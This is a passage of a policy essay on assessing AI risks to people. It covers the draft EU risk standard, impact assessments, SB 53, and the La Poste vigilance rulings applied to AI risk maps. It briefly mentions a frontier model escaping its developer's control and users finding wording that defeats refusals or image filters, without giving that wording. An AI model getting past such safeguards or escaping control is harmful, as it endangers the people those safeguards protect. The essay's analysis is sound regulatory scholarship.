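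The scope seems to have been less settled a few months earlier. In February, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) described the draft as covering risks with potential impacts on "individuals, organisations, markets and society at large", while a revised scope awaited approval. The May text excludes the company's losses, but it also counts damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure only when that damage can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider might likewise leave out a diffuse harm, such as lost trust in news photographs, unless someone could tie it to a particular right.

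### Who decides what is acceptable

The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A provider can therefore measure the harm to people correctly and still decide how much of it is acceptable based on its own interests.

Suppose 10,000 qualified applicants with career gaps go through the sorting tool in a year, and it wrongly rejects 600 of them. Changing a setting would cost the developer €50,000 and bring the number down to 300. Retraining the tool on better data would cost €600,000 and bring it down to 100. If the developer sets the acceptable rate at 3%, it can stop after changing the setting, but at 2% it has to retrain. Choosing 3% saves the developer €550,000 and leads to 200 more wrongful rejections every year. The assessment includes the applicants' losses, but the developer may have set the acceptable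 rate based on its own costs.

The draft contains some checks. The provider's management needs a policy for setting the criteria, and annexes cover interferences with fundamental rights and the evidence behind the criteria. The provider must also take account of the state of the art. But the draft defines this as what is "generally accepted as good practice in technology", so if competing tools also reject 3% of such applicants, the developer could argue that its own rate is normal.

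The AI Act itself is stricter. It requires providers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, with no exception for expensive measures, which suggests that the developer should retrain the tool. A regulator could insist on this, but the Act lets providers of recruitment tools check their own compliance without an outside assessor, so a regulator might look at the criteria only after something has gone wrong.

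There are good reasons not to put a number in the standard. An error rate that is tolerable in an exam-scoring tool could be disastrous in a surgical robot. A fixed limit might also encourage providers to do just enough to meet it, and it is hard to say how much discrimination would be acceptable. Medical device makers, too, set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The JRC wanted clear requirements for the outcomes providers must achieve, but it did not expect the standards to prescribe particular measures for every system.

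Still, a standard could let providers choose the number but restrict how they choose it. For example, it could forbid them to count their own costs, or require them to publish their criteria and the alternatives they rejected. When the European Commission reviews the final text, it checks, among other things, whether the standard is clear enough "to leave no room for arbitrary choices". A criterion that a provider can raise from 2% to 3% after seeing the cost of retraining would be hard to reconcile with that.

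Legislators can also decide themselves which AI systems to prohibit, as the EU did for sexualised deepfakes. From December 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amends the AI Act, bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose. It also covers systems for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

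Even under the ban, a provider has some discretion, because whether safeguards are adequate depends partly on the state of the art. The ban also defines intimate images narrowly. It covers exposed buttocks, so the picture of Daisy Dixon in a thong might fall under it. The picture of her pregnant in a bikini probably would not, because the EU excluded partially nude images that show no intimate parts.

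### Who writes the standards

Since providers will have so much discretion, it matters who writes the guidance on how to use it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that AI standard-setting was "dominated by a few large companies". It wanted the Commission to publish which organisations the experts work for and ensure that consultants disclose their clients.

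In its reply, the European Commission argued that industry has a central role because the work requires technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts on the committee. But according to ETUC, 146 of the 195 eligible participants answered the survey, and the organisers could not guarantee that the sample was representative. A head count also does not show who has the most time to draft and negotiate, or which independent experts have companies as clients.

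The Commission did not know the experts' employers. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct restricts what participants can reveal about one another's affiliations. The Commission also argued that the public has no right to see working documents, because standards become part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites them.

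Other groups also take part. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, chairs the working group responsible for the risk standard. Consumer groups, trade unions, the equality bodies' network Equinet and the children's rights group 5Rights are also involved, and the EU funds some of this work. For standardisation work in all fields, the consumer organisation ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000. These organisations represent some of the people AI may harm, but they still report difficulties with the cost and length of the process.

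The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. In October the Commission had proposed changes to the rules on standard-setting that, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), would speed up the work and increase participation by smaller firms. The changes would involve a wider range of companies, but not necessarily the people their products affect.

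The risk standard is still a draft and may change considerably. Its public enquiry in Germany ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), the entry for the text from DIN, the German standards institute. A companion standard on quality management, EN 18286, failed to win enough support from the national members in its enquiry, which closed in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. CEN and CENELEC revised it, and their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The Commission has since cited it in the Official Journal, and it became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Providers can therefore already rely on a European standard for organising their quality management, but not yet for deciding which risks to accept.

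The delay in the standards has also delayed the law. Articles 9 and 27 of the AI Act were due to apply from August 2026. Under the European Union's amendments, the rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. If the developer lawfully puts its sorting tool on the market before December 2027, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design.

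### Assessments that start from people's rights

Other assessments begin with the rights of the people affected. They differ in who carries them out, who gets to read them and what happens if the result is bad.

| Assessment | Who performs it | Who sees it | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (AI Act, Article 27) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | The market surveillance authority; public authorities also register a summary | No automatic ban on using the system |
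| HUDERIA (Council of Europe) | Any government or company that adopts it | Depends on national rules and on the body performing it | A plan to avoid or reduce the harm, with no legal force of its own |
| Data protection impact assessment | The organisation that decides how and why to use personal data | Mostly internal; the regulator if a high risk remains | Consultation with the regulator, which can forbid the use of the data |
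| Systemic risk assessment (Digital Services Act) | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | The European Commission and auditors, later the public in edited form | A duty to reduce the risk, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

Article 27, in the version adopted in 2024, applies to deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system in their work. Before first using the system, a deployer must describe how and for how long it will use it, which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what specific harm it could do to them. The deployer must also plan for human oversight and how it will respond if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must then notify the authority of the results.

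The duty leaves large gaps. A city council that used the sorting tool to recruit staff would have to carry out the assessment, but a supermarket chain using the same tool on far more applicants would not. The deployer does not need the authority's approval, so a council could report serious risks to applicants and still go ahead. In December 2025 the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law published a guide to these assessments together with the Danish Institute for Human Rights. As ETUC summarises it, the guide treats the assessment as a "decision-making milestone" before deployment. An organisation that treated it this way would have to be willing to abandon the system.

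HUDERIA is a method for assessing the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The AI committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted it in November 2024. The assessor starts with the context in which the system will operate and the people it could affect, engages with those people, judges how serious and how likely the effects on their rights are, and draws up a plan to deal with them. The plan should avoid harm where possible, and otherwise reduce it or compensate for it. HUDERIA covers more kinds of harm than Article 27 does, including harm to democracy that no individual could easily sue over. But it is voluntary, so an organisation that wants to hide the harm its system does can ignore it.

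The data protection impact assessment is older and has stronger consequences. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must carry one out before using personal data in a way likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The assessment covers the risk to those people, not the organisation's risk of a fine. If a high risk would remain despite the planned safeguards, the organisation must consult the regulator, which can give advice or prohibit the plan.

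This duty would probably apply to the supermarket chain that Article 27 leaves out, since the tool evaluates applicants using their personal data. However, the chain itself judges whether a high risk remains. If it decides its safeguards are good enough, it does not have to consult anyone outside the company or publish the assessment. As with prEN 18228, the organisation that would have to pay for further safeguards decides whether they are necessary.

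The Digital Services Act leaves less to the company's own judgement. The largest platforms must assess their systemic risks at least once a year, and before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessments must cover illegal content, fundamental rights, civic discourse and elections, gender-based violence, public health, and physical and mental well-being. Independent auditors check the assessments, though the platforms pay them.

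These categories include harms that rarely cost a company anything, such as damage to public debate, and harms to people who have never used the platform. The European Union has also made this assessment the starting point for assessing AI systems under the AI Act when they are built into one of the largest platforms, as Grok is built into X. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform in the EU.

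### How good the completed assessments are

Nobody can yet judge how well Article 27 works, because the duty to carry out these assessments has not taken effect. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights has interviewed providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and ETUC reports that the agency's study shows a rights-based approach to be feasible. Feasibility does not show whether finished assessments find the harms that later occur. The evidence from other assessments is patchy and mostly discouraging.

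Organisations sometimes use AI systems without assessing their risks. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that Dutch central government bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the AI systems they were using, even though a scandal over childcare benefits had already made algorithms a political issue in the country.

An organisation can also complete an assessment but start from the wrong premise. South Wales Police used live facial recognition on passers-by in Cardiff, and Ed Bridges, who believed the cameras had scanned him, took the force to court. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that the police's data protection assessment was deficient. The police had assumed that the technology did not infringe the right to privacy, so they had not properly assessed the risk to that right or planned how to address it.

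Regulators can get companies to improve their assessments. In October 2023 Britain's data protection regulator provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks that its chatbot, My AI, posed to users, including children aged 13 to 17. Snap produced a more thorough assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024. But the chatbot had already been available for months when the regulator intervened, so the new assessment could not prevent any harm users had already suffered.

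The largest platforms published their first risk assessments under the Digital Services Act in late 2024. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a network of campaign organisations, reviewed them in March 2025. It criticised the platforms for paying too little attention to risks from their own design, as opposed to what users post, and for giving little data to show that their safeguards worked. Campaigners are likely to want more than companies provide, but they could make these criticisms only because the reports were public. Outsiders can rarely review data protection assessments in this way.

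These cases are not a representative sample, because courts and regulators mostly see assessments after someone has complained, and a good assessment that stopped a harmful project would leave little public trace. Still, the cases suggest that an assessment is more useful when someone outside the organisation can read it and send it back.

### Deaths and damage above a threshold

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have their own safety frameworks. They test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and commit to certain safeguards before releasing a model with such capabilities. These frameworks do cover harm to outsiders. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic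 damage, regardless of how much OpenAI would have to pay.

This is a strength, because no company could pay for a disaster on that scale, and a register of company losses would greatly understate the harm. A developer that follows such a framework will also delay or cancel a release when the framework requires it, a consequence that most of the assessments in the table lack.

California turned part of this practice into law with SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight,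 or escaping its developer's or user's control.

Large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks, along with summaries of their assessments when they release new frontier models. They also report to the state's Office of Emergency Services on catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They do not have to withhold a model after a bad result, but the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of the rules or of their own framework. They write that framework themselves, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become a concern.

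In the EU, a voluntary code of practice plays a similar role for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. It also leaves each provider to set out and justify its criteria for accepting a risk. The provider must specify who within the company is responsible for that risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work of managing them, and providing assurance that this work is sound. A well-run assurance function could challenge a criterion that suits the provider too well, but it would act on the provider's behalf.

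A high threshold makes sense for a framework about catastrophes, because testing for rare disasters takes scarce expertise that smaller harms could easily use up. California also has separate laws for some smaller harms, including one on companion chatbots. But a company could wrongly treat its safety framework as its whole record of harm to people. That record would omit the rejected job applicants and the 2,000 people in the image service's sexualised fakes. It could also omit deaths. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations, more than 50 people would have died, but probably not in a single incident, and not in any of the ways that SB 53 lists.

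## How to map harms: the La Poste judgments

The French vigilance law sets no minimum number of victims for a serious harm, and a vigilance plan should not cover the company's own losses. La Poste, the French postal group, still included those losses in the scales it used to score risks. Two Paris courts later examined the plan and found its risk map inadequate, though not because of those scales.

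### The union's complaint

La Poste delivers letters and parcels and runs a bank. It had nearly 250,000 employees when the case reached court. The union SUD PTT thought the group's plan did too little about harassment, stress at work and the treatment of subcontracted workers. It pointed to strikes by undocumented workers at depots of two parcel subsidiaries, Chronopost and DPD, and to the death of a subcontractor's undeclared worker after a workplace accident in December 2012. La Poste answered that the examples involved either fraud by people without work permits or negligence by a contractor it had since dropped, and that courts had cleared its subsidiaries.

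The union sent formal notices in July 2020, December 2020 and May 2021. La Poste revised its plan during this period but maintained that it complied with the law. The union sued in December 2021 and asked for a penalty of €50,000 for each day the company delayed.

In its *Jugement rendu le 05 Décembre 2023* (2023), the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris gave the union part of what it wanted. It ordered La Poste to complete its risk map, assess subcontractors against the specific risks on that map, publish a real monitoring scheme, and work out its alert mechanism with the unions.

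The court refused to make La Poste publish a list of its suppliers. There could be thousands of them, and their names may be trade secrets. It also refused to order specific measures against undeclared work or harassment, because the law lets a judge require suitable measures but not choose them. The union wanted La Poste to end a contract as soon as it found a subcontractor using undeclared labour. The court noted a press report that some undocumented workers had stayed on at a site after their first employer lost the contract, so ending contracts might not protect them. It left the decision about ending contracts to the company and its stakeholders. It set no daily penalty, since La Poste had been improving the plan every year.

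La Poste appealed against all four orders, but the Cour d'appel de Paris, in its *Arrêt du 17 juin 2025* (2025), confirmed every part of the judgment that was before it, again without a penalty. The company had to pay the union €5,000 in costs for each round. In a press release the same day, La Poste (2025) called this a "partial confirmation" that had no impact on the company. It said that part of the first judgment had not been in dispute on appeal and that it had already carried out that part. According to the ruling, however, La Poste challenged all four orders.

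### How company risk got into the plan

The courts examined the plan for 2021, which La Poste published in March 2022. The company had built its vigilance map into its existing risk management system and adopted that system's vocabulary. La Poste wrote that it had assessed its exposure to the "risk of non-compliance" with the duty of vigilance, which is a risk to the company itself.

La Poste scored each risk by probability and gravity, with four levels for each. Gravity covered damage to business activity, finances, legal position, image and people, and only the last of these is clearly about the people harmed.

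La Poste did not explain in the plan how it combined the five kinds of impact, but the choice could matter a great deal. Suppose it had scored each from 1 to 4 and taken the average. The death of a subcontractor's undeclared worker might score 4 for people and, if nobody held La Poste responsible, 1 for everything else, an average of 1.6. A computer failure that stopped parcel deliveries for a week might score 4 for activity, 4 for image, 3 for finances, 2 for legal position and 1 for people, an average of 2.8. If La Poste had used the highest score instead, both would get a 4.

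For suppliers in France, La Poste relied on ratings by AFNOR, the French standards body, which had assessed 118 sectors for risks to human rights and working conditions, fair business practice and the environment. AFNOR rated the consequences of each risk on four counts: financial, legal, organisational and reputational. None of these measures what happens to the worker, so the rating reflects the harm already multiplied by the pass-through rate. La Poste's purchasing department used the ratings to pick 11 high-risk categories, including delivery, cleaning and temporary work, and its divisions added five more.

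The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris quoted both scales at length and criticised neither. It objected to AFNOR's map only because a general ranking of sectors did not explain what caused the risks. The Cour d'appel de Paris did not quote the gravity scale, and it mentioned AFNOR's map only to describe how La Poste had chosen its 11 categories. So no French court has ruled in this case that a company must not measure the gravity of a harm by its own losses.

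The lower court said the map was meant to analyse how the company's activities could affect people's rights, health and safety, and the environment. The appeal court called severity the determining criterion and cited UN Principle 24, under which companies should first address the harms that are most severe or that delay would make irreversible. A risk score that rises with bad press is hard to reconcile with either statement. A future claimant could make that argument, but SUD PTT did not win on it.

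### Three faults in the map

The first complaint the courts upheld was that La Poste described its risks too generally. Its entry for discrimination in its French operations listed only the grounds: gender, age, health or disability, sexual orientation, origin, and political, trade union or religious beliefs. Any employer in France could have published the same entry, and it did not show whether the problem lay in recruitment, promotion or the allocation of delivery rounds.

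On appeal, La Poste defended its broad description of risks. It argued that a broad description captures every form a risk might take, that causes vary between countries and suppliers, and that publishing a list of causes would reveal confidential information. The appeal court replied that a company need not publish all its risks, and may describe the worst ones briefly, but must still be precise. The lower court had already suggested that a company could protect sensitive details by keeping a fuller map private, with figures for each operating unit, as long as the public version precisely identifies the risks its activities create.

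The map also left out causes. According to the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, a company should look for the specific factors that could turn a risk into harm, such as the type, location and physical conditions of the work, and the supplier's contract, size and resources. La Poste had listed child labour and forced labour among its risks but not illegal work, although the appeal court found from the case file that this risk was prominent. Asking how small delivery subcontractors recruit their drivers would probably have revealed it.

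The third fault was in how La Poste ranked risks. It first assessed gross risk, which is the risk before the company's safeguards are counted. It then judged how well those safeguards worked and published the net risk, which is what remains after they are counted. It rated whole themes at once, so everything from child labour to data protection shared a single rating.

| Net risk in the 2021 plan | In France | Abroad |
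|---|---|---|
| Own activities: human rights | Minor | Broadly controlled |
| Own activities: health and safety | Minor | Broadly controlled |
| Own activities: environment | Minor | Broadly controlled and limited; low for waste |
| Suppliers: human rights | Minor overall, moderate in nine purchasing categories | Limited |
| Suppliers: health and safety | Same rating as above | Controlled |
| Suppliers: environment | Same rating as above | Limited |

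It is impossible to tell from these ratings where La Poste should start. The lower court found that counting the safeguards first had reduced the risks to a similar, low intensity and obscured the priorities. "Controlled" describes the company's confidence in its own measures and, as the appeal court noted, is not a degree of gravity.

The method is also circular. A company is supposed to use the map to decide which measures it needs, but La Poste drew its map assuming that its measures already worked. In a single year, it lowered the rating for health and safety in France from moderate to minor, on the grounds that its safeguards were "mostly" operational and efficient. If those safeguards were weaker than it thought, the map would have given it no reason to check.

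The Cour d'appel de Paris therefore ruled that the map must identify, analyse and rank the most serious risks "distinctly and independently of the measures implemented". It must also include harm that is actually occurring, whereas La Poste's method referred only to potential risks.

La Poste had objected that ranking by gravity alone distorts the scores, since a terrible event may be very unlikely. The court did not exclude probability. Its press summary, *Premier arrêt au fond de la chambre 5-12 de la cour d'appel* (2025), describes the risks a map must highlight as both the most serious and the most likely. A risk's gravity determines whether it belongs in the plan, and its probability can then help to rank it.

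### Checks and indicators tied to the map

La Poste had a fairly elaborate system for checking its suppliers. Each supplier filled in an online questionnaire, an AFNOR assessor examined the documents of those with poor scores or in high-risk categories, and some of these suppliers were then inspected on site. The lower court called such tools potentially effective but found them inadequate, because without a proper risk map nobody could tell whether La Poste was aiming them at the worst risks.

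Two examples persuaded both courts. The mail and parcels division sensibly checked subcontracted drivers' licences and alcohol levels, but the risk map did not include road safety. Illegal work was also missing from the map, and the checks for it were incomplete. The questionnaire for suppliers with fewer than ten employees had no question about work permits for people from outside the EU, and the union argued that in transport the danger was greatest in these small firms. La Poste said it would add the question.

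The monitoring had a similar weakness. La Poste published figures on sick leave, workplace accidents, energy use, and the number of supplier audits and alerts received. It also highlighted its gender equality results and its third consecutive year ranked first worldwide by the rating agency Vigeo Eiris. The appeal court objected that La Poste had chosen the indicators itself and had not explained what its measures had achieved against serious harm. It held that monitoring must reflect the plan and be closely linked to the measures in it. The lower court had said more bluntly that, apart from publicising outside recognition of the company's policies, the report was of little use for judging whether they worked.

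An audit count measures the auditors' activity. To monitor illegal work, La Poste would need to know how many undeclared workers the audits found, what happened to those workers, and whether the same subcontractors used undeclared workers again.

### What La Poste changed

La Poste had replaced its gravity scale by the time of its *Plan de vigilance 2025* (2026). The new scale scores the impact on people and the environment by how bad the harm is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to put right. For health and safety, the score for how bad the harm is runs from no injury, through less than 30 days off work and then 30 days or more, to death. The score for how hard the harm is to put right runs from harm that can be put right immediately to harm that would take more than two years or is irreversible. The scale no longer includes finances, legal position or image.

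| | 2021 plan | 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Damage to activity, finances, legal position, people and image | Degree of harm, number of people, difficulty of putting it right |
| Published ranking | Net risk | Gross risk |
| Content of an entry | A type of harm with a short description | The circumstances, the possible effects and the people affected, often with causes |
| Illegal work | Absent | A separate risk in subcontracted handling and delivery |
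| AFNOR's sector ratings | Basis for choosing purchasing categories | One of several criteria for choosing them |

La Poste introduced the new scale in its *Duty of care plan 2024*, which was published before the appeal ruling, so that ruling cannot explain the change. The company attributed the scale to OECD standards, and it was also preparing for the EU's reporting rules on double materiality at the time. The first judgment came before the change and may have prompted it, but it did not call for a new scale.

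Other changes match the courts' criticisms more closely. La Poste now lists 13 priority risks for its own activities. One is road and workplace accidents, which covers both employees and members of the public whom a delivery driver might hit. La Poste now lists illegal work as a separate risk, whereas in 2024 it treated it as a factor that worsened other risks. Talks with unions and other stakeholders in 2025 led the company to add the danger to staff from hazardous substances in damaged parcels.

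Naming causes also seems to have made the measures more specific. When La Poste analysed its delivery accidents, it found that one type of electric vehicle, the Staby, had a disproportionate share of them. It began refitting the vehicles and made all their drivers repeat their training. The plan is evidence that La Poste mapped the harms better and focused its response more, but it doesn't show whether accidents then fell.

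Some of the old problems remain. The entry for discrimination in mail and parcels still doesn't identify a particular practice or a group at risk. The entry for illegal work highlights countries with weaker labour laws, although the cases the union brought were in France. La Poste also maps in detail only those of its 473 subsidiaries most exposed to risk. This is practical but needs care, since omitted subsidiaries became an issue in the later Yves Rocher case.

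Risk to the company may also still influence which suppliers La Poste examines. La Poste selected purchasing categories by total spending and by a sector rating from the firm EcoVadis. In 2025 it added AFNOR's ratings, the share of its entities that use each category, and its influence over the suppliers. It then scored the risks in the chosen categories on the new, people-based scale. If AFNOR still rates consequences for the buyer, a sector that is dangerous for workers but poses little risk to La Poste could be excluded before anyone applies that scale. Selecting by total spending has a similar drawback, because a small contract can involve very dangerous work.

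### What an entry for an AI system would name

No court has applied these rulings to AI, and the French law covers only the largest companies. The suggestions below about what AI risk assessors could borrow are inferences.

"Risk of biased or discriminatory output" would be the equivalent of La Poste's discrimination entry. It could appear in the risk register of almost any AI company, so it doesn't help this one decide what to do. A useful entry would name the system, the use, the group harmed and the cause. For the tool that sorts job applications, it might read as follows:

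- **System and use:** the sorting tool, where employers reject low-scoring applicants before anyone has read their applications.
- **Group harmed:** qualified people who left work for a time because they were ill or caring for a relative.
- **Cause:** most of the successful applicants in the training data had worked without a break, so the tool gives lower scores to people with gaps.
- **Harm:** they lose the chance of a job and usually never learn why.

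The right measure depends on the cause. If the training data is at fault, the developer can retrain the tool. If employers have set the cut-off score too high, retraining will help less than limiting how employers can use the scores. If an entry mentions only bias, the developer could pick whichever measure is cheaper.

The factors that the lower court wanted La Poste to examine translate quite easily:

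| Factor in the judgment | Possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|
| Sector and nature of the activity | What people use the system for |
| Location | The countries and languages in which they use it |
| Business relationship and its legal framework | Whether the developer runs the system or sells access to it, and on what terms |
| Size, structure and resources of partners | Whether customers have trained staff to check the results |
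| Physical conditions of production or service | Where the training data comes from, and how the people who label it work |

Publishing causes could be risky for some AI systems, because a detailed account of how users get past an image filter, for example, would help others do the same. The lower court's distinction between a detailed internal map and a precise public one would suit this case. The company could publish that users make sexualised pictures of real women from ordinary photographs, and keep the wording of the successful requests to itself.

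### Scoring harm before and after safeguards

Suppose the sorting tool still wrongly rejects 600 qualified applicants with career gaps each year. As a safeguard, the developer now requires a recruiter to reread every rejected application, and it estimates that recruiters will reverse 95% of these wrongful rejections. A smaller fault is that the tool cannot open some scanned applications. Recruiters don't see these applications either, so 40 qualified people a year are never considered.

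| Fault | Wrongly rejected, before safeguards | After, if recruiters rescue 95% | After, if recruiters rescue half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career gaps | 600 | 30 | 300 |
| Unreadable scans | 40 | 40 | 40 |

On a map of net risk alone, the scans come first and the career gaps look like a minor problem. Adding the gross figures shows that 570 people a year depend on busy recruiters disagreeing with the tool. The developer should therefore find out whether recruiters do disagree with it. It could plant applications from qualified people with career gaps among the rejected ones and count how many the recruiters pick out. That count would also be the kind of indicator the appeal court asked for, because it measures a particular safeguard against a particular harm, which the number of recruiters who have completed a training course would not do.

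A gross score is also useful when someone proposes to remove a safeguard. If sexualised fakes are a minor risk only because of a company's filters, but the company has recorded only that the risk is minor, a manager may see little danger in offering a mode with fewer filters.

### When the safeguard is part of the product

Gross risk can be unrealistic because it describes a product without the safeguards it is sold with. Assessing a car without brakes would reveal little about the dangers of driving one that has them. In its 2024 plan, La Poste called gross risks "theoretical" and not specific to the group, since any company with similar activities would share them. If gross risks are no more than that, ranking them could lead a company to focus on dangers it has already dealt with.

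Assessing harm without safeguards is harder for AI than for parcel delivery. It is easy to imagine a driver without safety training, but a language model's trained refusals of dangerous requests are part of how the model works and can't be removed separately. The developer could test a version from before that training, but no customer will ever use it, and the results might make a well-protected model look as dangerous as one developed carelessly.

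The company can answer much of this by publishing both scores and stating which protections it left out of the gross one. A protection can reasonably count as a safeguard if it could fail, be switched off or be bypassed while the rest of the product kept working. A filter on an image service can fail in this way, so it counts as one. The absence of nude pictures from a model's training data is closer to a property of the product. Refusals fall in between, since users sometimes find wording that defeats them. It therefore makes sense to score the model both with its refusals working and with users getting past them.

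This leaves some room for manipulation, because a company could declare most of its safeguards part of the product and report a low gross risk, though it would at least have to do so openly. La Poste's 2025 plan defines gross risks more strictly than the previous year's plan did, as those inherent in the group's own characteristics and activities, leaving aside only its internal measures for managing them.

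Despite its faults, the 2021 plan contained a good rule for untested safeguards. Where La Poste had not interviewed a foreign subsidiary about its safeguards, it set the net risk equal to the gross risk. An AI developer could likewise count no reduction in risk from a filter or a human reviewer until it had evidence that they worked.

A developer also needs both scores: the net score to judge whether a system is safe enough to release, and the gross score to see which harms it must keep watching afterwards. The appeal court required a ranking that ignores the safeguards, but its ruling does not prevent a company from showing the remaining risk next to it. La Poste has so far published only net ratings for 2021 and only its priority gross risks for 2025, so a reader cannot see in either plan how much difference the company believes its safeguards make.

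## Ranking harms by how severe they are for people

The Paris appeal court cited Principle 24 of the United Nations Guiding Principles when it told La Poste to put its most severe risks first. Under the commentary to Principle 14, severity depends on a harm's "scale, scope and irremediable character", not on its cost to the company. A harm's salience is the priority it gets on this basis.

### Scale, scope and irremediability

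Scale is how grave the harm is for those who suffer it, and scope is how many people it affects. Irremediability is any limit on restoring them to a situation at least as good as the one they were in before. In its AI guidance, the OECD adds likelihood and gives examples of each factor:

| Factor | What the company asks | Examples from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How grave is the harm? | A system helps decide the length of prison sentences; someone generates explicit images of a person to harass and blackmail them |
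| Scope | How far does it reach? | Biased recommendations in a welfare system end financial aid for thousands of families |
| Irremediability | Can anyone restore what people had before? | A chatbot recommends self-harm to a user |
| Likelihood | How probable is it? | A fifth of a chatbot's users report that it shares violent content |

A harm can be severe on one criterion alone, according to the United Nations' guide *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012). Compensation makes a harm remediable only to the extent that it restores what the person had. A refund can restore a customer's €500 loss, but a payment of €20,000 does not delete a sexualised fake from the phones of people who saved it.

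Delay can make a harm harder to remedy, which is the third criterion. The UN's example is a group of unfairly dismissed workers who have to move away to find work, which makes it harder to give them their jobs back. With a fake image, there is much less time to act. A service that takes it down within an hour may prevent most of the copies.

Severity also determines how much a company has to do. In an example from the UN guide, a trader with fewer than ten staff buys minerals from a conflict area and is expected to have safeguards that match the danger. By the same reasoning, five people running an app that undresses women in photographs could not use the small size of their business to excuse weak safeguards.

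The criteria only compare harms with one another, so every company has a most severe harm, even if it is mild. The ranking leaves out any harm that nobody has identified.

### Why a grave but unlikely harm can come first

Many risk registers score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. For example, a travel company's chatbot might very rarely encourage a suicidal user and often give wrong advice about baggage fees. The first harm might score 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood, giving 5. The second might score 2 and 5, giving 10, so wrong advice about fees would score twice as high as a possible death.

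The United Nations accepts that probability matters for harms that have not happened yet, but holds that a low probability alone cannot justify giving a severe harm lower priority. Before delaying action, a company must consider whether the harm could be put right afterwards. A death cannot be put right, so the travel company should address the risk to the suicidal user first.

The OECD gives likelihood more weight, judging a harm's significance by both its severity and its likelihood. If one harm is grave but unlikely and another is mild but common, the OECD expects the company to monitor both and respond to the one the company "considers most significant at that time". A company could follow this guidance and still begin with the baggage fees, as long as it could defend the choice.

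Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, describe a "severity-first" method in which the assessor sets a threshold for severity and estimates probability only for the harms above it. An assessor who filtered by probability first would discard an improbable suicide before considering its severity. In their reading, the AI Act tends to put severity first. It bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, however unlikely it is to harm a particular passer-by.

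The method also relies less on probabilities, which are easy to get wrong or to present favourably. If one conversation in ten million encourages suicide, the risk per conversation looks negligible, but a chatbot that holds five million conversations a day would have about 180 such conversations a year. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a company can choose whichever way of counting suits it.

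Ranking harms strictly by severity sets no minimum likelihood, and neither does the UN guide, so an imaginative assessor can connect almost any product with a death. A workable rule might be to require a plausible way the product could cause the harm, and then to rank the grave harms by probability, much as the appeal court allowed in La Poste's case.

### The image service's harms in a new order

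The three harms from the hypothetical image service each had a 50% chance of happening, so likelihood does not affect their order here.

| Harm | Scale | Scope | Irremediability | Place in the register | Place by severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised fakes | Grave | 2,000 people | High, because copies survive | 2 | 1 |
| Lost trust in news photographs | Unknown for any one person | Possibly millions | Probably high | 3 | 2, or perhaps 1 |
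| Faulty output | €500 per customer | 10,000 customers | Low, because a refund is enough | 1 | 3 |

Faulty output was first in the register because the company would pay for most of it, but it comes last when harms are ranked by how severe they are for people. It may not count as a human rights impact, which the UN defines as an effect that reduces an individual's ability to enjoy their rights. Losing €500 rarely has that effect on a business, though it might on a self-employed photographer with no savings.

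The fakes rank above the faulty output even without the crude price of €20,000 per person. They would still rank higher with 200 victims instead of 2,000, because their scale and irremediability would not change.

Lost trust is harder to rank. Suppose an assessor scores each criterion from 1 to 4 and adds the scores, a method neither the UN nor the OECD prescribes. The fakes might get 4 for scale, 2 for scope and 4 for irremediability, a total of 10. Lost trust might get 4 for scope and 3 for irremediability, but its scale is unknown. Depending on the scale score, its total could be anywhere from 8 to 11, so it could rank below or above the fakes.

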